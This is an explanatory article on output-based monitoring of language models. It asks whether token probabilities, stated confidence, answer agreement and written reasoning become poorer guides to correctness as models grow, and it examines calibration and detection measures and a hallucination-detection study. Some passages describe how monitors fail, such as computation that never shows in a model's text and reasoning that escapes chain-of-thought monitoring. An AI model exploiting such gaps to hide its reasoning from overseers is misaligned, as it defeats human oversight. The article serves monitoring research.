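# Output-based monitoring of language models, and whether it becomes less reliable as models grow

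## What output-based monitoring is, and the claim about larger models

Output-based monitoring means judging whether a language model is right, or trustworthy, from its text and the probabilities it gives to the pieces of that text, without reading its internal activations. People who run language models need a check like this because a false answer can be as fluent as a true one, and they often have only the output to examine.

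Researchers disagree about whether this kind of evidence becomes less reliable as models grow. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DRIFT* that larger models may do more computation that never shows in their text, which would make the text a poorer guide. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were better at estimating whether their own answers were right. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "less reliable" and "larger" can each mean several things.

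### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The result is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it at random, a step known as sampling, adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

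Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and at temperature 1 the model gives 80% to "Canberra", 15% to "Sydney" and 5% to "Melbourne". At temperature 0.5, the same logits give about 96%, 3% and less than 1%. The model and the order of the three cities are unchanged, but the new probabilities make the model appear much more confident. A monitor that uses these probabilities therefore has to account for temperature.

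A language model turns text into logits through a series of layers. Each layer updates a vector for every token and passes it on, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. Bhatnagar and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, whose hidden states hold 3,584 numbers per token in each of 28 layers. That comes to roughly 100,000 numbers per token, none of which appear in the text a reader sees.

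Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Token probabilities carry information about correctness because this objective rewards a model for giving 80% to continuations that occur 80% of the time, and penalises it for giving them 99%. Post-training is whatever training the developer does afterwards, including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes replies that people or automatic checks score highly more likely. Rewarding good replies does not by itself push probabilities to match frequencies.

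### What a monitor is for, and what it can read

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to notice mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. For a single answer, the system can accept it, flag it to the user as doubtful, abstain, or send the question to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. Choosing among these options requires a score for each answer and a threshold at which the system acts.

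Four signals can supply the score.

- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced. A common score, which Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use as a baseline, is the average of their logarithms, taken either over the first few tokens or over the tokens that make up the answer proper.
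- **Self-reported confidence** is a statement of certainty that the model writes as text, such as "I am 90% sure".
- **Agreement among answers** comes from putting the same question several times. If eight replies in ten say Canberra, the monitor trusts the answer more than if the replies scatter.
- **Written reasoning**, also known as chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the reason for reading it: when a model thinks out loud, a larger share of the relevant computation takes place in language.

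Token probabilities have a weakness that the other three mostly avoid. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a low probability may reflect a choice between wordings rather than doubt about the fact. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats this confusion as basic to language models.

Outsiders are also losing access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read them, but most people use the strongest models through an interface where the provider decides what to return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google provided token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that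 OpenAI has withdrawn them for its reasoning models. That paper's benchmark includes thirteen methods that need logits, hidden states or other internals, and none of them could be run on the three closed frontier models in the comparison.

A monitor that has only the model's text can still ask the model how sure it is and compare repeated answers. Repetition takes many calls for an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, since ten samples at each of fifty steps is five hundred calls. For that reason, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests only methods that ask for the model's uncertainty in the prompt. The text can also include the model's written reasoning, which the developer always has but an outside user has only if the provider shares it. Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026)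 did this in *Pinocchio* with replies from seven language models. Given one right and one wrong reply from those models, neither of which it had seen before, their judge scored the right one higher about 86% of the time, without access to any probabilities.

### The claim, and the opposite expectation

Bhatnagar and colleagues developed their argument about model size from their work on a detector that reads hidden states. They compare a language model to a student in an exam who can feel "I don't know this" but would never write it on the answer sheet. They argue that the middle layers carry features related to confidence, which the last layers discard because predicting the next token does not require them. Larger models have more capacity and may do more of this hidden computation, which would make their final text less faithful to what happened inside. They write that "the gap between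 intermediate representations and surface outputs may widen with model scale".

Bhatnagar and colleagues offer the idea as one possible explanation of why their detector did better on larger models, and they did not track any output signal across the same sizes. Their claim is also about the gap between how well a model's text and its hidden states work as guides. If a larger model's text is a somewhat better guide than a smaller model's, and its hidden states are a much better one, they are right about the gap, but output-based monitoring has still become more reliable.

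More direct measurements support a related worry about written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps has less need to write down the decisive ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability is greater in models with lower perplexity, meaning those that predict text better after pretraining. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies. This claim is narrower than the one in *DRIFT*, because a model could leave steps out of its reasoning and still give a good probability for its final answer.

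Some evidence supports the opposite expectation. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that larger models gave their answers matched their accuracy more closely. The researchers also had the models propose answers to open questions and then give the probability that a proposed answer was true. Most measures of this self-evaluation improved with size, which the researchers took to suggest that the ability to check an answer grows faster than the ability to produce one. If so, larger models should be easier to monitor, because they do part of the checking themselves.

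Much of the later work also finds that larger models are better calibrated. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several such studies, but its own tests, which check whether confidence stays consistent when the wording changes, show only a mild gain with size, and that gain varies with the method and the model.

### Three things "less reliable" can mean

An operator might release any answer with a confidence of at least 95% and send the rest to a person. This rule works only if about 95% of the answers given 95% confidence are right. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and the claim about larger models could mean that their confidence is less calibrated.

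Another operator has staff who can check fifty answers a day, and wants them to check the fifty most likely to be wrong. This operator needs the signal to rank wrong answers below right ones, an ability called discrimination, and the absolute scores don't matter. The claim could mean that **the signal is worse at this ranking** in larger models.

Calibration can improve without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose a model says "90% sure" after every answer. If it is right 60% of the time, it is badly calibrated, and if a larger version is right 90% of the time, the larger version is perfectly calibrated. Neither model helps the staff choose their fifty, because the stated confidence is the same for every answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found something close to this in practice. Median stated confidence stayed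 between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task it tried, and calibration improved with size because accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that hardly changed. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder case, in which adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved the calibration of self-evaluation and not its ranking.

The claim could also mean that **errors become rarer but the remaining ones are harder to find**. For example, a small model might get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, with a monitor that catches 300 of the errors. A larger model might get 100 wrong, with the monitor catching 40. Undetected errors have fallen from 100 to 60, so users are better off. But the chance of catching any given error has dropped from 75% to 40%, and someone worried about a rare, serious mistake is right to be alarmed by that.

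Output-based monitoring can become less reliable as models grow even if hidden computation does not increase. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector can pick up errors that come from missing knowledge, but not those that come from false training data or faulty logic. If growth fills in missing knowledge first, the hesitant errors that the detector catches disappear and the confident ones it misses remain. The text would still reflect the model's internal state as faithfully as before, but that state would itself be mistaken, so reading the hidden states might not help either.

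An experimenter can tell this apart from a real loss of signal by holding the questions and the errors fixed while changing the model. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this by using 1,436 hard multiple-choice questions on which three models of different sizes gave the same answer, right in 780 cases and wrong in 656, so that accuracy is identical. The Brier score, an error measure that reflects both calibration and discrimination, got worse with each step up in size. By contrast, the Pythia models in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) all did little better than chance on an exam-style benchmark, and the larger ones were better calibrated because their confidence was lower. The 2026 comparison covers only three models, and the paper acknowledges that questions on which all three agree are probably either very easy or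 very hard. Still, the two results show that larger models are not always better calibrated when accuracy is similar.

### What "larger" means

Scale means the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining computation, which usually rise together. Kadavath and colleagues trained all four of their models on 850 billion tokens. Since pretraining computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, their largest model had about 65 times the parameters and computation of the smallest, and their trend reflects increases in both. For most other model families, outsiders can't determine even how parameters and computation changed together. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares four families but cannot separate the effects of model size, data amount and data mix, because three of the four developers have not published the details.

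The definition must exclude post-training because it can change a signal without changing the parameter count. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' probabilities looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a simple temperature change largely corrected them. In a comparison between a small pretrained model and a large chat model, that miscalibration would have looked like an effect of size. OpenAI makes the same distinction for written reasoning. It links lower perplexity to reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over how its written reasoning looks.

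Hidden computation can also vary without a change in parameter count. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times and so does more computation per token without extra parameters. The amount of computation a model uses while answering also varies, and the operator has some control over it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that the smaller model was easier to monitor, though it used more computation in total.

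## Measuring whether a monitor works

To test a monitor, an experimenter needs a set of answers, each with a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Most of the measures researchers use to summarise such a set change when the model becomes more accurate, even if the monitor is no better or worse. Larger models are usually more accurate, so the choice of measure can by itself make monitoring appear to improve or decline with size.

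One example illustrates all the measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers and gets four of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right.

### Calibration

Most papers measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

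$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

$n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ their average confidence and $\bar y_b$ the share that are right. In the example, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. An ECE of zero would be perfect. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the self-reported confidence of 15 models in *Confidence Bench*. They used ten groups of equal width and noted that the result is sensitive to this choice.

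The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The ten answers score 0.225, where lower is better. If the model had stated its overall accuracy, 60%, as its confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.24, so using two levels of confidence improved its score by only 0.015.

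ECE and the Brier score both improve when accuracy does. If a model reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.40 on both. If a larger version is right 98% of the time, both scores fall to 0.02, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the opposite case, a model with 80% accuracy that reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE works out at 0.16, eight times that of the larger model, yet a user could identify every error from the reported confidence.

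A Brier score should therefore be compared with the score a model would get by always stating the same confidence. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and it always states $a$, it scores $a(1-a)$, which can never exceed 0.25. In *Confidence Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103, better than the 0.143 it would have got by always stating 82.7%, so its confidence carried information about particular answers. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is too high for any level of accuracy alone to explain and resulted from severe overconfidence. In each family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score, but some of that advantage comes from giving more right answers.

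### Discrimination

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. The ten answers contain six right and four wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

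AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of errors that the monitor flags, called recall, against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, called the false-alarm rate, as the threshold for flagging an answer varies. AUROC depends only on the order of the monitor's scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, since self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of answers can take only a few values.

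AUROC compares pairs made up of one error and one right answer, so it doesn't directly depend on how many of each there are. For example, a model that always reports 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 whether it is right 60% or 98% of the time, because every pair is a tie. Accuracy can still affect AUROC indirectly.

Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model which is better at a task also has more information for judging its own answers. In a two-way choice, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, a stronger model's right answers tend to lie further from the borderline, while its errors stay close to it, so its confidence separates the two better even if it uses its information no more efficiently. They correct for this with a ratio from psychology that compares the information in the confidence ratings with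 the information in the answers. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, this ratio did not differ significantly across three such tasks, but AUROC did, and it was higher on the tasks the model did better. An AUROC that rises with size therefore need not mean that larger models have more insight into their errors, though it does mean that their confidence ranks errors better, which is all an operator needs.

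Rare errors also make AUROC less certain. A monitor that flags 80% of errors and 10% of right answers has an AUROC of 0.85. With 400 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% margin is about 0.02 either way. With 40 errors it is about 0.06, and two models of different sizes could easily differ by that much through chance. When a model makes no errors, there are none to compare with its right answers, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the measure undefined.

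Grading mistakes also distort the measured AUROC more when the model makes fewer errors. Suppose an automatic grader marks 2% of right answers as wrong. These false errors are actually right answers, so a monitor can't distinguish them from the other right answers. With 600 right answers and 400 errors, the grader adds 12 false errors, which lowers a monitor's measured AUROC from 0.85 to 0.84. With 960 right answers and 40 errors, it adds 19, about a third of all the apparent errors, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.74.

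A grader can also make more errors on some models than on others. Cacioli compared four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions, and measured what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right could be removed using token probabilities. Early versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, without exception. But the automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because the right words were inside a longer sentence. With better labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses the general case, in which labelling errors that correlate with the monitor's score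 bias the AUROC. If larger models write longer answers, this kind of grader could create a false trend with model size.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real errors, which matters to an operator who pays people to check them. In the ten-answer example, flagging everything at 60% confidence gives five flags, three of them errors, so precision is 60%. Recall is 75%, because the flags include three of the four errors.

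Precision depends on how common errors are. The earlier monitor flags 80% of errors and 10% of right answers. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 320 errors and 60 right answers, so its precision is 84%. If only 40 are wrong, it flags 32 errors and 96 right answers, and its precision falls to 25%. The monitor is the same in both cases, but in the second, right answers are so much more common than errors that false alarms outnumber the errors it catches.

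The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUC-PR. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated scores for 1,000 positives, the cases a classifier is meant to find, and for either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, using the same score distributions each time. When the negatives increased from 1,000 to 10,000, the AUROC of one simulated classifier stayed at 0.8, but its precision at the threshold where it found half the positives fell from 75% to 25%.

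The level that random guessing reaches moves too. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) show in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that random scores earn an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives, here the error rate $e$. Even the worst possible ranking earns something:

$$\text{AUC-PR}_{\min}=1+\frac{(1-e)\ln(1-e)}{e}$$

This minimum AUC-PR is about 0.005 when 1% of cases are positive and about 0.31 when half are. Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling AUC-PR so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1, which they say reduces the effect of the base rate but doesn't remove it. For the monitor above, as the error rate drops from 40% to 4%, ordinary AUC-PR falls from 0.78 to 0.22 and the rescaled version falls from 0.72 to 0.20.

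### Answering only when confident

A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. In the ten-question example, answering everything gives 60% accuracy at full coverage, and answering only at 90% confidence gives 80% accuracy at half coverage. The accuracy-coverage curve plots this trade-off for every confidence threshold. Some papers plot the error rate instead. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the areas under the two curves carry the same information, because one is 1 minus the other.

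If confidence is pure noise, the curve is flat at the model's overall accuracy, so a more accurate model has a higher curve even when its confidence is uninformative. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a common attempt to correct for this by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would give, but the result still varies with accuracy. Traub and colleagues also found that a few very confident errors can dominate the area. In an image-recognition test with 446 errors, the most confident errors were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, and they made the worse of two systems look better.

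Traub and colleagues propose measuring the share of all answers that are undetected errors, averaged over every threshold. With accuracy $a$, it equals

$$(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Under this formula, accuracy can outweigh the quality of the monitor. A model that is right 60% of the time with a perfect ranking scores 0.08, which is worse than the 0.02 scored by a model that is right 96% of the time with a ranking no better than chance. The operator is better off with the second model, even though its confidence is less informative.

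All of these areas depend only on the order of the confidence scores. If the order stays the same, an error counts equally whether the model was 60% or 99% sure of its answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) takes the level of confidence into account by scoring the decision to answer or abstain over a range of possible penalties for a mistake. A right answer with confidence $s$ scores $s$ and a wrong one scores $s+\ln(1-s)$, so a mistake at 60% confidence scores −0.32 and a mistake at 99% scores −3.6. Larger and more accurate models tended to score better, but on short factual questions all twelve models tested had negative scores. Since abstaining scores zero, a user who relied on the models' stated confidence would have done worse, on average, than one who never accepted an answer.

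### What rarer errors do to an unchanged monitor

The table applies several of these measures to the monitor that flags 80% of errors and 10% of right answers.

| Measure | 40% of answers wrong | 4% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the monitor labels correctly | 86% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 84% | 25% |
| AUC-PR | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy of the answers it lets through | 87% | 99% |
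| Undetected errors per 1,000 answers | 80 | 8 |

Detection accuracy, the measure in the top row, is easy to misread because a monitor can score well without detecting any errors. At a 4% error rate, a monitor that flags nothing has a detection accuracy of 96%, which is higher than that of the useful monitor in the table. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and always says it knows the answer would appear 80% accurate about itself without any self-knowledge.

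### The knowledge-graph experiment

Much of the worry that larger models make less detectable errors comes from *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), a controlled study at Google DeepMind. It examines fabrications, false statements presented as fact, which most papers call hallucinations. When an ordinary language model gets a fact wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data, the model failed to memorise it, or the model learned a falsehood from the data. Hron and colleagues removed this doubt by training their own models on data they controlled completely.

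The data came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. A triple might link an album to the name of a song through the relation "track". The researchers turned the triples into strings of text and trained models with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters to predict the next token. The smallest sample, 1% of the data, held about 6.5 million triples, and the researchers trained some models on it for 200 passes. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and had it complete the object. They counted the completion as a fabrication if it matched no object listed for that pair in the training data.

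On a fixed set of data, models fabricated less when they were larger and trained for longer. The best model still got about 5% of the facts in its own training data wrong, or about 1.5% when the researchers set the temperature to zero. Reaching 5% took a model roughly ten times larger than the usual compute-optimal size. Models of a given size fabricated more when trained on more data, because almost every triple was a separate fact to memorise. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

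Hron and colleagues then trained detectors to catch the fabrications that remained. They had each model produce five objects for every subject and predicate at temperature 1, checked the objects against the database, and used 90% of the results to train the detectors and 5% to test them. They set two tasks:

- In the **sentence task**, the detector received the subject, the predicate and the complete object, and judged whether the object was fabricated.
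- In the **token task**, the detector received the model's internal representation of one token at a time and had to identify the first token that departed from every valid answer.

They also built two kinds of detector. A **head** detector kept the language model's weights fixed and added a small trained output layer. A **full** detector started as a copy of the language model, and training could change all of its weights. They trained a separate detector for each language model, so a larger model also had a larger detector.

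Hron and colleagues found that full detectors outperformed head detectors, and that detection accuracy generally rose with the size of the language model. But a detector that finds nothing is 95% accurate when only 5% of answers are wrong, so they turned to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) instead. AUC-PR fell as the models grew and their fabrications became rarer, and the precision-recall curves for the largest models were generally the lowest. The paper concludes that although larger models fabricate less, "detecting their remaining hallucinations becomes increasingly hard".

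### Are the remaining errors harder to detect?

The argument depends on AUC-PR being independent of the error rate, but earlier work on precision-recall curves shows that it is not. Hron and colleagues claim this independence in the caption to their main plot and give it as their reason for preferring AUC-PR to accuracy. They also say in their limitations section that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors, and that they did not adjust for it beyond using AUC-PR and precision-recall curves.

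McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that show where the error rate enters. Let $t$ be the suspicion score of a randomly chosen error, $F(t)$ the share of right answers with a higher score, and $S(t)$ the share of all answers with a higher score. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[F(t)\right],\qquad \text{AUC-PR}=1-(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(t)}{S(t)}\right]$$

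Only the formula for AUC-PR contains the error rate $e$, both directly and through $S(t)$. McDermott and colleagues compared classifiers on one dataset, so $e$ was the same for all of them and could not give any of them an advantage. In the DeepMind experiment, each language model wrote its own answers, so each detector faced a different error rate.

The fall in AUC-PR could be due entirely to errors becoming rarer. In the table, the unchanged monitor's detection accuracy rises from 86% to 90% while its AUC-PR falls from 0.78 to 0.22, the same two trends that Hron and colleagues found. A detector would have to improve a great deal to keep its AUC-PR steady while errors became ten times rarer. The published results are therefore compatible with detectors getting worse, staying the same or even getting somewhat better on larger models.

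AUROC would help to decide between these, and Hron and colleagues did not report it. It should be cheap to work out, because each point on a precision-recall curve corresponds to one point on the AUROC plot once the error rate is known:

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\text{recall}\times\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Another check would be to randomly discard correct answers from the larger models' test sets until every set had the same error rate, and then compare AUC-PR. Neither check would be enough, because the detectors' training data was also unbalanced. A detector trained on answers that are 95% correct may rank answers less well for that reason alone, so the experimenters would need to equalise the training sets too.

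If AUROC still fell after all this, the cause would probably be a change in the kinds of error that remain, because a model's AUROC is an average over its errors. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.9 on hesitant errors and 0.5 on confident ones. If a model makes equal numbers of each, its overall AUROC is 0.70. If a larger model makes far fewer hesitant errors, so that nine in ten of its errors are confident, the overall figure drops to 0.54, even though the monitor handles each kind as well as before.

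The experiment also provides little evidence about output-based monitoring, because the head detectors read hidden states and the full detectors were retrained copies of the language model itself. Hron and colleagues present the full detectors as an approximate upper limit on what a model could achieve by critiquing its own answers. If fabrications by larger models did escape these detectors, that would be a problem for monitoring internal states too, so it can't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. In the token task, however, head detectors often did best on a layer before the final one, which fits the idea that the last layers discard something useful.

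The models were also small by present standards, and the triples lacked the repetition and varied wording of ordinary text. The detectors were tested only on failures to recall something the model had been trained on, not on errors of reasoning or false beliefs learned from bad data.

### Later evidence

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) comes closest to repeating the comparison with ordinary language models. It tests a detector that checks whether a model gives consistent answers about the key facts in its output, on versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. AUC-PR was similar at all three sizes, with moderate gains for the larger models on two of the three question sets. Random guessing would score an AUC-PR equal to the share of answers that are wrong, which the paper reports. For the smallest model, the detector scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.63 on the three sets, compared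 with 0.65, 0.69 and 0.49 for random guessing. A detector this close to chance on two of the sets has little room to get worse, so the flat trend is weak evidence against Hron and colleagues.

There is better evidence that the mix of errors differs between models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models the same questions repeatedly and separated the errors that a model repeated consistently from those that varied. Detectors based on agreement between a model's answers scored 0.35 to 0.46 lower in AUC on the consistent errors. Part of that gap is built in, because the researchers sorted the errors by the same property that the detectors use. But the gap persisted in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when they kept the same groups and measured variation in wording or meaning instead. Consistent errors made up 16% of the total in one model and 77%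 in another, so a detector's overall score can differ between models just because of the mix.

*The Detectability Gap* does not tie these differences to model size, but *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) does, for programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some requests were theoretically impossible, and others relied on software packages with plausible names that do not exist. Models with up to 7 billion parameters went along with the theoretically impossible requests 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with 80 billion or more. Size helped much less with the invented packages. In the closest comparison, between two gpt-oss models that differ mainly in size, the larger accepted 80% of them and the smaller 79%. So growth removes some kinds of error faster than others. The paper did not test whether the kinds that remain are also harder to detect.

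*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) makes the related claim that fabrications in long answers snowball faster in bigger models. But errors could multiply faster within an answer while each one remained as easy to detect as before.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Someone who claims that larger models are less calibrated should report the expected calibration error (ECE) and say whether confidence is too high or too low. They should also compare the models on questions where all are equally accurate, or show that confidence itself changed, because a change in accuracy alone can change the ECE.

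AUROC is the right measure for testing whether a monitor's signal becomes worse at ranking errors above correct answers as models grow. The result needs a margin of error because accurate models make few errors to test on. Humans also need to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, because grading mistakes distort the result most when errors are few. AUC-PR cannot show such a decline unless the models being compared have equal error rates.

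Testing the claim that errors become rarer but harder to find requires two numbers. The first is the share of errors the monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as flagging 10% of correct answers. The rate must be fixed because any monitor can catch more errors by flagging more answers. The second is the number of undetected errors per 1,000 answers. Reporting both for each kind of error would show whether the monitor now misses errors it used to catch or the model no longer makes them.

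Precision and AUC-PR are still the right measures of how much checking it takes to find each error. With the monitor in the table, finding an error takes about 1.2 checks when the error rate is 40% and four when it is 4%. As models improve, each remaining error takes more checks to find, even when errors are no harder to tell apart from right answers. The total number of checks still falls, from 380 per 1,000 answers to 128.

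## Confidence from token probabilities

Token probabilities need the least extra computation of any signal a monitor can use, because the model already computes them to write its answer. Researchers have also measured them across more model sizes than most other signals. In pretrained models, they have tended to become better calibrated as the models get larger. How well they rank right answers above wrong ones has changed much less.

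### From logits to a score

Suppose someone asks a model "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and only three tokens have a real chance of coming first. "George" has a logit of 5.0, "Mary" 3.5 and "The" 2.0. At temperature 1, the software raises $e$ to the power of each logit, which gives 148.4, 33.1 and 7.4, and divides each result by their sum, 188.9, to get probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The software draws "George". The model then gives "Eliot" a probability of 96% as the next token and, after "Eliot", gives 90% to the marker that ends the answer.

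| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| George | 0.786 | −0.241 |
| Eliot | 0.960 | −0.041 |
| end marker | 0.900 | −0.105 |
| Whole answer | 0.679 | −0.387 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three, 68%. Products of many probabilities soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the sequence log-probability is

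$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

Every extra token lowers this sum, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing the sum by $T$. For "George Eliot" the average is −0.13, equivalent to a probability of 88% per token. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of minus this average. It is 1.14 here, and would be 1 if the model had given every token a probability of 100%.

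Averaging can hide a single doubtful word. If a sentence has nineteen tokens at 99% and one, a person's name, at 30%, the geometric mean is still about 93% per token. Scoring only the tokens that make up the answer itself, as Huang and colleagues did in one of their baselines, reduces this problem.

Two other scores look beyond the token that the software happened to draw. Maximum probability is the probability of the likeliest token at a given step. When the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice question, it is the model's confidence in the option it prefers. Token entropy takes in the whole distribution:

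$$H_t=-\sum_k P_t(k)\log P_t(k)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it was 0.62 at the first step of the example. It can differ between cases that have the same maximum probability. If the top token has 60% and one other token has the rest, entropy is 0.67, but if a hundred other tokens share the rest equally, it is 2.5. A monitor usually averages the entropy across the answer's token positions.

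The score that ranks answers best may be a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. In one set of results in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71, ahead of token entropy at 0.69 and sequence probability at 0.68. But its calibration error was 0.74, compared with 0.52 for sequence probability. On these results, perplexity is the best of the three for sorting answers to check, but none of them should be read as a percentage without correction.

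### Why a low probability may not mean doubt

George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so an answer that begins with "Mary" may also be right. So may one that begins with "The", since it could continue "author of *Middlemarch* is George Eliot". The model could therefore be certain of the author and still give "George Eliot" only 68%, because the remaining probability goes to other ways of naming her.

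If the full sentence has eight more tokens after "The", each at 90%, its probability is 1.7%, one-fortieth that of the short answer. Length normalisation narrows the gap to 64% against 88% per token, but doesn't close it, because "The" was an unlikely opening. To get the probability that George Eliot wrote the novel, rather than the probability of one wording, a monitor would have to add up the probabilities of every answer that names her, and there are too many to list. Methods that sample several answers and group them by meaning, such as semantic entropy, approximate the sum.

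This weakness can grow with model size. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question and used the answers' log-probabilities to estimate entropy over whole answers. They expected low entropy when the model knew the answer, and on trivia questions their largest model had lower entropy when it was right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC of this signal fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs, so high entropy no longer indicated that the model was stuck. They concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows, especially for larger models.

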